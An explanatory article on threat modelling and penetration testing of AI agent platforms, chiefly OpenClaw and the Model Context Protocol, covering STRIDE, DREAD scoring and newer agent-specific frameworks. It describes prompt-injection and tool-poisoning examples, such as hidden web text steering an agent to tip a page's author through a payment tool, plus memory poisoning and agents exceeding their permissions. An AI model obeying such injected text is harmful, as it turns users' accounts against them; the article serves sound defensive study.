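# Automated penetration testing and STRIDE threat modelling of AI agent platforms and their tools

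## What an agent platform is and how its security is reviewed

An AI agent platform is software that runs a language model in a loop and lets it act through tools, which are functions that read a file, open a web page, send a message or run a command. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent platform turns some of the model's text into actions. These actions often happen on the user's machine and with the user's accounts, so a mistake or a manipulation has effects outside the conversation.

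Security reviewers examine these platforms with two methods they already used on other software. Threat modelling starts from a drawing of the system and lists what could go wrong in each part. The STRIDE checklist for threat modelling is named after the initials of the six kinds of failure it covers: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into the running system, and in automated penetration testing AI agents carry out the attack.

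The running example here is OpenClaw, an open-source platform created by Peter Steinberger. It was first released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). The project was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January, and within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its popularity drew scrutiny from researchers, who had filed 470 security advisories against it by mid-April.

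Their account of the architecture dates from that April. At the end of August the developers released OpenClaw 2.0, which added shared cloud sessions, stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions and approval controls, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). A later page of OpenClaw's documentation, *Agent loop*, still describes a gateway, an agent runtime, skills and stored sessions. The outline below therefore still applies, though particular controls may have changed.

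### One request, from message to memory

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven components: a channel system, a gateway, a plug-ins and skills system, an agent runtime, a memory and knowledge system, a model provider and a local execution environment. A single request passes through nearly all of them. Suppose a user away from home messages the agent on Telegram to ask which file in the laptop's downloads folder is the largest.

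The message arrives at the channel system, a set of adapters for Telegram, Discord, Slack and other messaging services. The Telegram adapter checks the sender against a list of people who may command the agent, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it on. OpenClaw had 15 such adapters in April, and each checked the sender with its own code because there was no central component for identifying senders.

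The gateway is the platform's central service. The chat adapters, the agent runtime, the machines that run commands and the operator's command line all connect to it, and it must authenticate each one. It also queues messages so that two requests in one conversation do not start overlapping runs, and it holds commands that are waiting for a person's approval.

The agent runtime then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. OpenClaw builds this text from a base prompt, the instructions of installed skills, some start-up files, the earlier conversation and the new message. Labels mark where each part begins and ends, but these labels are also text. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and a web page the agent fetched earlier as parts of one document.

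The runtime sends that document to the model provider, which may be an outside service, such as the one behind Claude or GPT, or a model on the user's own hardware. The model produces either prose for the user or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For the question about the downloads folder, the model would output a call for a list of files and their sizes, but the call would not yet have run on the laptop.

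The runtime extracts the tool call from the model's output, checks the arguments against the tool's declared format and runs the call. It handles file reads and web fetches within its own process. Shell commands go back through the gateway to local execution, a privileged process on the user's machine that compares the text of each command with a list of permitted commands and checks whether anyone has approved it. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the command can then run either in a sandbox container, which separates it from the rest of the machine, or directly on the host, with full access to the host's files and processes.

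The list of files goes into the context window, and the runtime calls the model again. The model may then output another tool call or the answer, which goes back through the gateway and the adapter to Telegram. By default, OpenClaw allows each model attempt 48 hours, so this cycle can run for a long time without anyone watching.

OpenClaw keeps the session's history, including what the agent has read, and feeds it into later turns. In February 2026 MITRE (2026), the research organisation that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, reported that the platform stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, without giving them a trust level or an expiry date. Text from a stranger's website could therefore return in a later turn with the same standing as something the user had typed.

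### Tools and instructions from outside

Some tools come with the platform. Many others connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published on 25 November 2024. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection to every assistant that used it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user interacts with. It holds the conversation, asks for consent and enforces security policy. The host creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates, either on the same machine or over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification, includes the design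 principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

That principle limits what is sent to a server but does much less to limit what comes back, because text from every connected server can end up in the same context window. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) on tool annotations treats risk as a property of the whole session. Reviewing each server separately therefore does not show that the combination is safe.

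The inward flow begins before the model calls any tool. When a client requests a server's list of tools, the server returns a definition of each one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool, whose definition contains a name, a one-sentence description (the tool gets the current weather for a location) and a schema with a single parameter, the city or postcode. The client passes the description to the model, which uses it to determine when to call the tool, so whoever writes the server also writes part of the model's input.

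The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behaviour, unless the server is trustworthy. It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most clients nevertheless accept servers' descriptions without rigorous checks.

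As of December 2026, the current version of MCP is 2026-07-28, the fifth release of the specification. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Earlier versions opened each connection with a handshake and could keep a session. The main change, described by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026), is that every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. A server that has to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, issues an identifier, which the model passes back with the next call. The specification warns that for authenticated servers this identifier is only a name, and that the server should check the caller's permission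 every time.

According to the network company Akamai, whose analysis appears in SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), this redesign removes several weaknesses in the protocol itself but leaves developers more to protect, including the state that clients now hold. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) names agent identity and enterprise security as one of five priority areas. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes a plan for two releases a year from then on. A security finding about MCP therefore needs a version number, and studies from the first half of 2026 mostly describe the older design, which used sessions.

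Outside text can also enter through skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the platform loads into the agent's context. A skill for filing expenses might explain which spreadsheet to open and which columns to fill. The model reads a skill rather than calling it like a tool. OpenClaw takes skills from a public registry called ClawHub or from a local folder, and the April version loaded their instructions at the start of a session. The runtime assigned these instructions the same level of trust as the operator's. According to MITRE, third-party skills also ran with the agent's full privileges. Installing a skill was therefore more like installing a program than saving a document, even if the skill contained only text.

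### Model output as a control signal

In a conventional application, the code determines what the program does, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to look for a bug in how it handles input. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that an agent platform is fundamentally different because the model's output is a control signal. When the model emits a tool call, the runtime executes a command, edits a file or sends a message. Every piece of text in the context window influences the model's output, so anyone who can supply some of that text can influence what the machine does. The gateway and runtime code must still be correct, but the code alone no longer determines what the system will do.

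Prompt injection attacks exploit this. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as untrusted content that gets into the prompt and overrides or subverts the intended instructions. Attackers can type their own instructions to the model (direct prompt injection) or hide them in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else (indirect prompt injection).

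Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a recipe page, where the page's author has hidden a line of white text on a white background. The line asks any AI assistant to finish with a compliment to the author's cat. If the summary ends with praise for the cat, the injection has worked, because the model has treated data as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe a more harmful variant, in which hidden text on a product-review page says that the user has agreed to tip the page's author, and the agent has access to a payment tool.

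Both cases pass ordinary access checks, because the message came from the right user, the page was public, and any tool call was well formed. The problem is why the model made the call, which neither the gateway's authentication nor the format check on the arguments covers.

### Two kinds of review

A threat model is a structured list of what could go wrong in a system, where it could happen, and what the system's makers do about it. Reviewers can write one before any code exists, as long as they have a design that shows the components, the flows of data between them, and the places where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. For the Telegram request, one entry might be that someone other than the user gets a message past the adapter's check of the sender. The entry records only a possibility, and reviewers cannot tell from the list whether a particular release of a platform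 has that weakness.

A successful penetration test can confirm that a weakness is real. The testers work on a running system, with its owner's permission, and have to show that an attack succeeds, so their report contains actual failures, with evidence. A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, since the testers may have run out of time or tried the wrong things.

Huang and colleagues carried out both kinds of review on MCP. They first used its design to list 57 threats across five components: the host with its client, the model, the server, external data stores and the authorisation server. They then tested seven MCP clients against four forms of one threat, tool poisoning, which is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. They left most of the 57 threats untested. Five of the seven clients had no mechanism for checking the metadata before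 the model read it. The threat list could not have shown this difference between clients because it treated them all as one component.

A threat model can also identify places to attack before anyone reports a vulnerability there. Suwansathit and colleagues listed the places where an attacker could interact with OpenClaw. Three of them had no reported vulnerability in the February data: the host's operating system, the interface to the model provider, and communication between agents. By mid-April each had at least one, for a total of six reports. This is modest support for the list, but a review based only on past incidents would have left all three out.

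Penetration tests differ in how much the testers know. In black-box testing, they have no access to the source code and work as an outsider would, sending input and observing the output. In source-based testing, also called white-box testing, they also read the code and can trace input to the point where a check is missing. A black-box test shows what an outsider can achieve, but it easily misses rarely used paths through the program. Reading the code reveals these paths, but it also turns up suspected flaws that prove unreachable in practice, so testers still need to check findings from the source on the running system.

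Research on MCP has used both approaches. The experiments on seven clients tested how the clients behaved. Hasan and colleagues had earlier analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of them, according to a summary by Huang and colleagues. OpenClaw publishes its code, so testers can use either approach or both.

The source code of an agent platform shows which tools a model can call, and under what conditions, but not which call it will make after reading a given page. The same input may also produce different output on another run, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the platform is secure. Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that, because language models are non-deterministic, formal methods cannot give the guarantees they can give for ordinary software, and that operators should expect security failures and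 monitor for them after deployment. They do not test a monitoring system. Their argument is a reason to read a clean test report narrowly, as covering only the attempts that the testers made on one version with one model.

When a reviewer finds a flaw, the usual public record is an advisory, a notice of one vulnerability in a product. It normally names the affected versions, rates the severity and points to a fix. Many advisories carry a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that identifies each flaw so that vendors and researchers know they mean the same one. For instance, CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in OpenClaw that MITRE described in February 2026. It involved cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request that another service accepts as the visitor's own. Here the service was the user's local gateway,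 and one click on a link could give the attacker control of the host.

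## How a STRIDE threat model of an agent platform is made

STRIDE began as internal guidance at Microsoft. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended that every product team go through STRIDE's six threat categories during the design phase. The memo appeared in a company journal and was not made public for more than a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*.

Kohnfelder and Garg separated three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any possible event that would harm the system's resources, a vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that lets the event happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. For example, on an agent platform, a stranger giving orders to somebody else's agent is a threat. A chat adapter that fails to check the sender is a vulnerability, and the message the stranger sends through it is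 an attack.

A STRIDE review starts from a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the designers' control, processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows carry data from one element to another. Microsoft's engineers noticed that certain threats tend to occur at certain kinds of element, so reviewers do not ask all six STRIDE questions about every element. The table below takes its properties and definitions from Shostack's *stride chart* (2007) and the convention on where each question applies from Hernan, Lambert and colleagues' *Threat Modeling*.

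| Category | Property at risk | Question | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Can someone pretend to be another person or component? | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Integrity | Can someone improperly change data or code? | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Can someone act and then plausibly deny it? | External entities, processes |
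| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Can someone see what they have no right to see? | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | Availability | Can someone stop or slow the service? | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Can someone do more than their permissions allow? | Processes |

Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, adds repudiation to the threats considered for data stores that serve as logs, since an intruder who deletes the log removes the evidence. By then, Microsoft's four-step procedure was to draw the system, list the threats, choose mitigations and validate the result. It had replaced brainstorming, which can work for experts but is hard to repeat and gives other engineers little guidance. In a shorter version by Shostack, the team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what to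 do about it and whether the work was good enough. W3C's *Web Platform* applies this version to browsers.

### Drawing the system

Suppose a small platform serves one user, who messages it from a phone. A gateway on the user's computer receives the messages, assembles the context window and carries out tool calls, so it also does the work that OpenClaw gives to a separate agent runtime. The model runs on an outside provider's servers. A mail tool reads and sends email from the user's account, and a memory file keeps notes from earlier conversations.

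In a first diagram, the user is an external entity; the gateway, the model and the mail tool are processes; and the memory file is a data store. Hernan and colleagues give some rules of thumb for checking such a diagram: data cannot come from nowhere, every store needs a reader and a writer, and data moves only through a process. The first diagram breaks the first rule because it includes incoming email but no sender. The reviewer therefore adds the user's correspondents as another external entity. The diagram now shows a path from anyone who knows the user's email address to the model's context window.

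Information passes both ways between the user and the gateway, between the gateway and each of the model, the mail tool and the memory file, and between the mail tool and the correspondents. Each arrow in a data flow diagram runs one way, so these five connections are drawn as ten data flows.

The reviewer next marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parts with different levels of trust. Here, boundaries separate the user's phone from the gateway, the gateway from the model provider, and the mail tool from the correspondents. The gateway, the mail tool and the memory file share the user's computer, so the reviewer puts them inside one boundary.

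Hernan and colleagues describe trust boundaries as perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, and drawing them for an agent platform takes even more judgement. The memory file sits on the trusted side of every boundary, but it may contain sentences that the agent copied from a stranger's email. A boundary drawn around a machine does not show this, and the standard symbols do not record where stored text came from, so the reviewer has to trace it.

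The language model is also hard to classify in the diagram. A hosted model is a web service that the platform's designers do not control, so under Microsoft's definitions it is an external entity, and by convention the reviewer considers only spoofing and repudiation. If the same model ran on the user's own hardware, it would be a process, and the reviewer would consider all six STRIDE threats. The model has the same influence over the mail tool in both cases, so drawing it as a process is the safer choice, although it adds four questions to the review.

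### Asking the questions

STRIDE per element means going through the diagram one element at a time. The two external entities need two questions each, the three processes six each, the memory file three, and the ten data flows three each, which makes 55 in total. If the memory file is also the only record of what the agent did, it counts as a log, and a question about repudiation brings the total to 56. Many of the answers will be dull or repetitive, but Hernan and colleagues consider some redundancy useful. The table gives one entry from each category.

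| Where | Category | What could go wrong | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Spoofing | Someone else writes to the gateway and passes for the user | Authenticate every sender at the gateway |
| Memory file | Tampering | Text from an email enters the file and later passes for the user's own words | Record the source of each note, and ask the user before storing outside text |
| Gateway | Repudiation | After an email goes out, nobody can establish whether the user asked for it | Log the request, the text the model read, the tool call and any approval |
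| Flow from gateway to model | Information disclosure | Private notes travel to the provider with unrelated requests | Send only the notes that the task needs |
| Mail tool | Denial of service | A flood of long emails uses up the user's paid model allowance | Limit the size and number of emails per run |
| Mail tool | Elevation of privilege | A stranger's email leads the model to send mail with the user's authority | Let the tool write drafts, and have the user send them |

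In the elevation-of-privilege entry, the mail tool is a confused deputy, a program that someone without authority induces to use its own authority. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo lists a similar threat among those that software alone cannot completely address. In that example, an administrator browses an untrusted website, or edits a document from an untrusted source, while logged in with full powers. An agent that reads strangers' email while it has access to its user's account is in much the same position. The memo also exempts desktop applications from elevation of privilege because the operating system separates ordinary users from privileged ones. A reviewer who took that exemption literally would skip the category for an agent on a laptop, where the risk is that the agent misuses its user's legitimate permissions.

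The same email could equally be filed under tampering, because the stranger has altered the model's input, or under information disclosure if the agent sends private notes in reply. Such overlaps are normal. Hernan and colleagues note that deleting a salesperson from a list could be denial of service, but they file it as tampering and advise readers not to worry much about the terminology. That is good advice for a design team, because the mitigation is the same under any heading. However, a count of threats by category depends on how the people filing them usually choose between headings.

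A variant called STRIDE per interaction examines each data flow together with its sender and receiver. It produces similar entries for this system, but the reviewer may be more likely to notice that a stranger is supplying the text, because they consider the correspondents and the mail tool together.

### Choosing and checking mitigations

Shostack lists four responses to a threat, in order of preference. The designers can change the design to remove the threat, apply a standard defence, cautiously devise a new defence, or accept the risk under a written policy. For the stranger's email, removing the mail tool's ability to send is a redesign, and a list of permitted recipients is a standard access control. A filter meant to detect hidden instructions would be a new defence, and the team should not treat it as equivalent to the other two. Microsoft's teams recorded threats as bugs and mitigations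 as features so that both went through the normal development process.

Validation means checking that the diagram still matches the code, that someone has asked the prescribed questions of every element, and that every threat has a response. These checks don't prove that the system is secure. Hernan and colleagues say they cannot show that parts which individually resist spoofing will still resist it when combined, and that threats often appear only when someone joins systems together. Users join systems in this way when they connect another tool to an agent, usually without updating the diagram.

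### Scoring with DREAD

STRIDE sorts threats by kind and gives no order in which to fix them. Many teams therefore add DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a 2007 post on a Microsoft blog, David LeBlanc, who had documented DREAD with Michael Howard in the book *Writing Secure Code*, traces it to a security drive on the Visual Studio product. The book told readers to rate each factor from 1 to 10, add the ratings and divide by five. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a course chapter, starts the scale at 0 and leaves out the division, so the score is simply:

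Total = damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability

LeBlanc pointed out a flaw in this sum. A nuisance that scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else totals 41 out of 50, the same as a hard-to-discover catastrophe that scores 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else. He proposed three levels per factor instead of ten and a formula that gives most weight to damage, but warned readers that Microsoft itself was hardly using it.

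Discoverability has drawn the most criticism, because it can change overnight when someone publishes the flaw. Microsoft's *Call to action and resources (threat modeling for drivers)* advises designers to assume that somebody will eventually exploit any vulnerability, and to rank threats by the other four factors. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* adds that raters don't agree on what separates a 6 from a 7 and tend to underestimate how easily others will find bugs in their own product. At Microsoft, DREAD scores repeatedly conflicted with the separate rules for bugs that outsiders reported. The company replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", a preset scale of severities for types of bug.

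### The 57 threats in the Model Context Protocol

Huang and colleagues published the fullest STRIDE model of agent tooling in March 2026. They treated the trust boundaries between its five components as validation checkpoints, so that an intruder who takes over one component does not automatically gain control of the next. The following distribution counts the rows in their threat tables. The authorisation server issues access tokens.

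| Component | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host and client | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Model | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Server | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Data stores and tools | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Authorisation server | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 6 | 22 | 1 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 57 |

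Tampering and information disclosure make up two thirds of the list. Tampering includes prompt injection, tool poisoning, command injection and the "rug pull", in which an update makes a trusted server malicious. The only repudiation threat is insufficient auditability, meaning logs too weak to support an investigation.

Huang and colleagues collected their threats from existing lists, including an earlier STRIDE study of MCP, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (a practitioners' list of common risks) and a ranking of 25 MCP vulnerabilities, and then assigned each threat a category. They did not derive the threats by asking six questions of each element, so the proportions in the table largely reflect what other people had already written down and are weaker evidence about MCP than they seem. Microsoft's convention would have raised repudiation at every process and every external entity,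 so the near absence of repudiation may be a gap in the lists rather than a strength of the protocol.

None of the 13 threats in the model's row is spoofing or repudiation, the only two categories that the convention prescribes for an external entity. A reviewer who drew the model as an external entity and followed the convention strictly would have found none of the 13 at that element, although some would probably have come up at the flows into and out of it.

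Huang and colleagues restricted each DREAD factor to a few values with fixed meanings, which partly addresses the complaint that the scales are undefined. Damage, for example, can be 0 for none, 5 for information disclosure, 8 or 9 for the compromise of non-sensitive data about users or administration, and 10 for destruction or loss of the system. Totals up to 10 are rated low, 11 to 24 medium, 25 to 39 high and 40 to 50 critical.

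| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 (critical) |
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 (critical) |
| Theft of client credentials | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 38.5 (high) |
| Exposure of configuration files | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 (low) |
| Tool name spoofing | 8 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 36 (high) |
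| Tool shadowing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 21 (medium) |

Huang and colleagues gave tool poisoning a score of 46.5 because they judged that it could destroy data or disable the system, was easy to discover and repeat, needed only a web proxy, and affected all users. Only prompt injection and command injection scored higher, at 47.5. This ranking was one reason they tested tool poisoning on seven MCP clients.

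They also concluded that the most severe vulnerabilities were on the client side, which does not follow from the scores. Of the eight threats they label critical, six belong to the server, one to the model, one (tool poisoning) to the data stores and tools, and none to the host or client. They argue separately for looking at clients because the client passes a server's tool descriptions to the model without checking them. That argument is persuasive without the scores, and it shows that the ranking of components depends heavily on which one a reviewer blames for a flaw that involves several.

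### How far the scores depend on the reviewer

A simple way to test a threat model is to compare the scores of entries that describe nearly the same event. Huang and colleagues describe the exposure of configuration files as a leak of API keys and authentication tokens through web servers, public repositories or files that anyone on the machine can read. They rate both damage and affected users at 0 and give the threat a total of 10. Theft of client credentials, which also gives an attacker working secrets, scores 38.5. On their own scale, information disclosure has a damage rating of 5, and that change alone would raise the total for exposed files to 15 and move the threat from low to medium. They also rate its discoverability at 0, meaning hard to discover, which is hard to reconcile with a key in a public repository.

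In both tool name spoofing and tool shadowing, a malicious tool passes for a legitimate one. Huang and colleagues put tool name spoofing under tampering and tool shadowing under spoofing, and the two threats' totals differ by 15 points. The clearest inconsistency is in how they score interception or alteration of traffic between client and server, which they list once as a client threat, with a total of 30, and once as a server threat, with 39.5. The totals differ because of the scores for exploitability and discoverability, which ought to be the same at both ends of a single connection.

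The scores vary partly because Huang and colleagues based those for the client, model and data store on the outside ranking of 25 vulnerabilities, but relied mainly on their own testing for the server. A few discrepancies look like mistakes. The five ratings for SQL injection add up to 32.5, but the printed total is 30. They also label the server's score of 39.5 critical, although it falls in the gap between the high and critical ranges.

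The damage scale has a more serious problem. It has no level for leaks of sensitive data, and it scores information disclosure in general at 5, lower than the 8 for non-sensitive data about individuals. As a result, extraction of confidential data totals 25, the lowest score that counts as high, while overloading the model with resource-intensive requests totals 38. Someone whose agent can read their email and passwords would probably reverse that order. The scores are a reasonable way to start a discussion about priorities, but a team that fixed only the threats rated critical or high would not fix exposed API keys.

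Reviewers also disagree about which threats belong on the list. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares 12 groups using STRIDE per element with ten using STRIDE per interaction. Average precision, the share of a group's listed threats that were correct, was 0.40 for STRIDE per element and 0.43 for STRIDE per interaction. Within each variant, precision ranged from zero to more than 0.8, so the choice of variant seems to have mattered much less than who applied it. One group listed 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. On average, the groups took about two hours and found between five and six correct threats.

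### Other systems built on language models

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) starts from a STRIDE-per-element model of a healthcare assistant. Patients or staff type questions into a web application, and an agent called the orchestrator plans the work, queries health records and outside services, and prompts the LLM. The diagram has eight trust boundaries, around the user, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, interaction with the LLM, external communication, LLM management and data logging. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a companion paper on the same assistant, lists concrete threats at each point where data crosses a trust boundary.

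Nagaraja and Bahsi treat data flows that cross a trust boundary as possible attack paths and assume that flows inside a boundary are secure, which keeps the model small. Hernan and colleagues gave internal flows lower priority but still examined them, because the designer might have drawn the boundary wrongly. Their caution seems right for an agent with stored memory, since hostile text that has crossed a boundary once can then circulate inside it.

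The healthcare study differs most from Huang and colleagues' in how it ranks threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that a threat attached to a single component is too vague to score, because nobody can judge its likelihood or harm without knowing what the attacker does next. They build attack trees for three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access. An attack tree is a diagram that works backwards from an attacker's goal through the steps that could achieve it. For instance, indirect prompt injection requires the system to read outside material without sanitizing it, and may lead the model to recommend a drug the patient must not take.

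They then rate the likelihood and impact of each harmful outcome from 1 to 5, based on the most feasible path to it, and multiply the two. Under this scheme, an exposed API key would be rated by the harm it makes possible, so it would not get the zero that Huang and colleagues gave it. The ratings still come from expert judgement, but a reader can see which path the experts assumed and dispute it. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works and sorts threats by severity and by the kind of deployment they affect, such as a chatbot or an agent.

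Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used STRIDE more narrowly, to choose which parts of OpenClaw's source code to inspect. They concentrated on three trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside resources. At each boundary they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows and which component mediates between them.

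They split tampering in two, because the code that puts untrusted text into a prompt differs from the code that lets untrusted data steer a tool. They also left out denial of service, because resource exhaustion generally shows only in a running system, and repudiation, because they regarded log integrity as separate from the coding flaws they were looking for. Both exclusions make sense for a search through source code. But repudiation is now almost absent from two of the most detailed STRIDE studies of agent software, even though on a platform where both a person and a model can send an email, it is unusually important to establish whether the person or the model decided to send it.

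In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether STRIDE reveals agent-specific threats. They studied a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, so a full review would involve 166 questions by Microsoft's convention. The researchers compared three published methods on only four processes, all of which use a language model.

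A method with STRIDE-based threat lists did not identify prompt injection for any of the four, in a system whose main input is email from outside. Two methods whose attack catalogues already included prompt injection identified it for all four. The comparison covers only one system, and the researchers themselves matched each method's output to the OWASP list. Still, the result is consistent with the approach of Huang and colleagues, who took prompt injection from the same list and then classified it as tampering. Prompt injection fits within the six STRIDE categories, but the categories alone would not lead someone who has never heard of it to think of it. None of the three methods identified supply-chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than its task requires.

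## Extensions of STRIDE for agents and software that automates them

Practitioners disagree about what to do when STRIDE fails to reveal an agent-specific threat such as prompt injection. Some keep the six categories and change how they diagram the system. Others add categories, redefine the existing ones, or sort threats by the layers of an agent's architecture. Several of these methods now come with software that generates the threat model.

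### Whether six categories are enough

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security-testing company Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE's categories still apply to AI, but that the idea that each part of a system has a fixed role does not. An agent is a process, but it also stores data, passes data on and makes decisions as a user would. One part of the system may treat it as a trusted insider while another should treat it as a possibly hostile outsider.

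Bishop Fox's example is an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox applies the six STRIDE categories and concludes that an ordinary program in the agent's place would face much the same threats. A later version can also buy tickets from outside vendors and write to the database of approvals, so someone could manipulate it into approving a purchase. Bishop Fox still classes that as tampering, but recommends a second framework, MAESTRO, for detailed work on such a system and advises teams to use it alongside STRIDE.

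The argument for keeping the categories is that they name security properties that don't depend on the technology. The approval database loses its integrity whether an intruder edits it or persuades an agent to edit it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) reports that an existing taxonomy of 38 MCP threats assigns each one to a STRIDE category, as Huang and colleagues did with their 57. However, a category as broad as tampering can cover almost any threat.

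Critics say STRIDE describes systems unlike AI agents. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, the post that introduced MAESTRO, Ken Huang (2025) says STRIDE misses poisoned training data, inputs designed to fool a model, unpredictable decisions, and agents that collude or exploit one another. *MCPThreatHive* adds that STRIDE covers deterministic behaviour and concrete actions, such as opening a file, whereas some attacks change a model's reasoning without changing the system's logic.

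Another problem is that the diagram can show the routes available to an agent, but not which of them the agent will combine. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, point out that the model decides at runtime which trust boundaries to cross. A single message might lead it to read a file, query a database and send the result to an outside address.

Bishop Fox's own example is perhaps the best argument for new categories. A vendor could move part of the ticket price into extra fees, so that an agent looking for the cheapest flight picks a more expensive one. The vendor has not impersonated anyone or altered anyone else's data, and the agent has stayed within its permissions. The agent could also book flights to the wrong San Jose without an attacker. Whether such a mistake belongs in a security review is debatable, but the vendor's trick probably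 does, and none of STRIDE's six categories describes it well.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one list both to sort known threats and to suggest unfamiliar ones. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, treats these jobs separately. He keeps his four questions for the whole system and offers a new mnemonic, similar to STRIDE, for the parts that use a language model.

### One threat in several frameworks

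Memory poisoning is a useful test of the proposals. An attacker gets false or hostile content into an agent's stored memory, where it influences the agent's later work. In the flight-booking example, text in a vendor's file might lead the agent to save a note that this vendor is the company's preferred supplier. Under ordinary STRIDE, this is tampering with a data store.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, unsafe tool use, subverted reasoning and misuse of memory. A separate category helps reviewers remember to consider agents. However, the original categories are defined by the property that fails, while A is defined by the type of target. Memory poisoning therefore fits both A and tampering, and two reviewers could reasonably classify it differently.

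Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six letters and change their meanings:

| Original category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI (2026) |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or the model |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources |
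| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training |

Memory poisoning fits best under tampering, although their explanation concerns permanent changes to a model's behaviour through its training data. A false note in memory leaves the model unchanged, and someone can delete it. The new meanings are also narrower than the old ones. Spoofing now means impersonating a model, which excludes a stranger who poses as the user in a chat. A reviewer who relied only on this table could therefore overlook one of the most basic threats to an agent platform, so the table is safer as a supplement to STRIDE than as a replacement.

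Mauri and Damiani published an earlier, unrelated framework, also called STRIDE-AI, in 2021. It covers the assets of machine-learning systems, such as datasets and training environments. Bandara and colleagues credit it to Zhou and colleagues in their text but to Mauri and Damiani in their reference list. A citation of STRIDE-AI therefore needs the authors and year to make clear which framework is meant.

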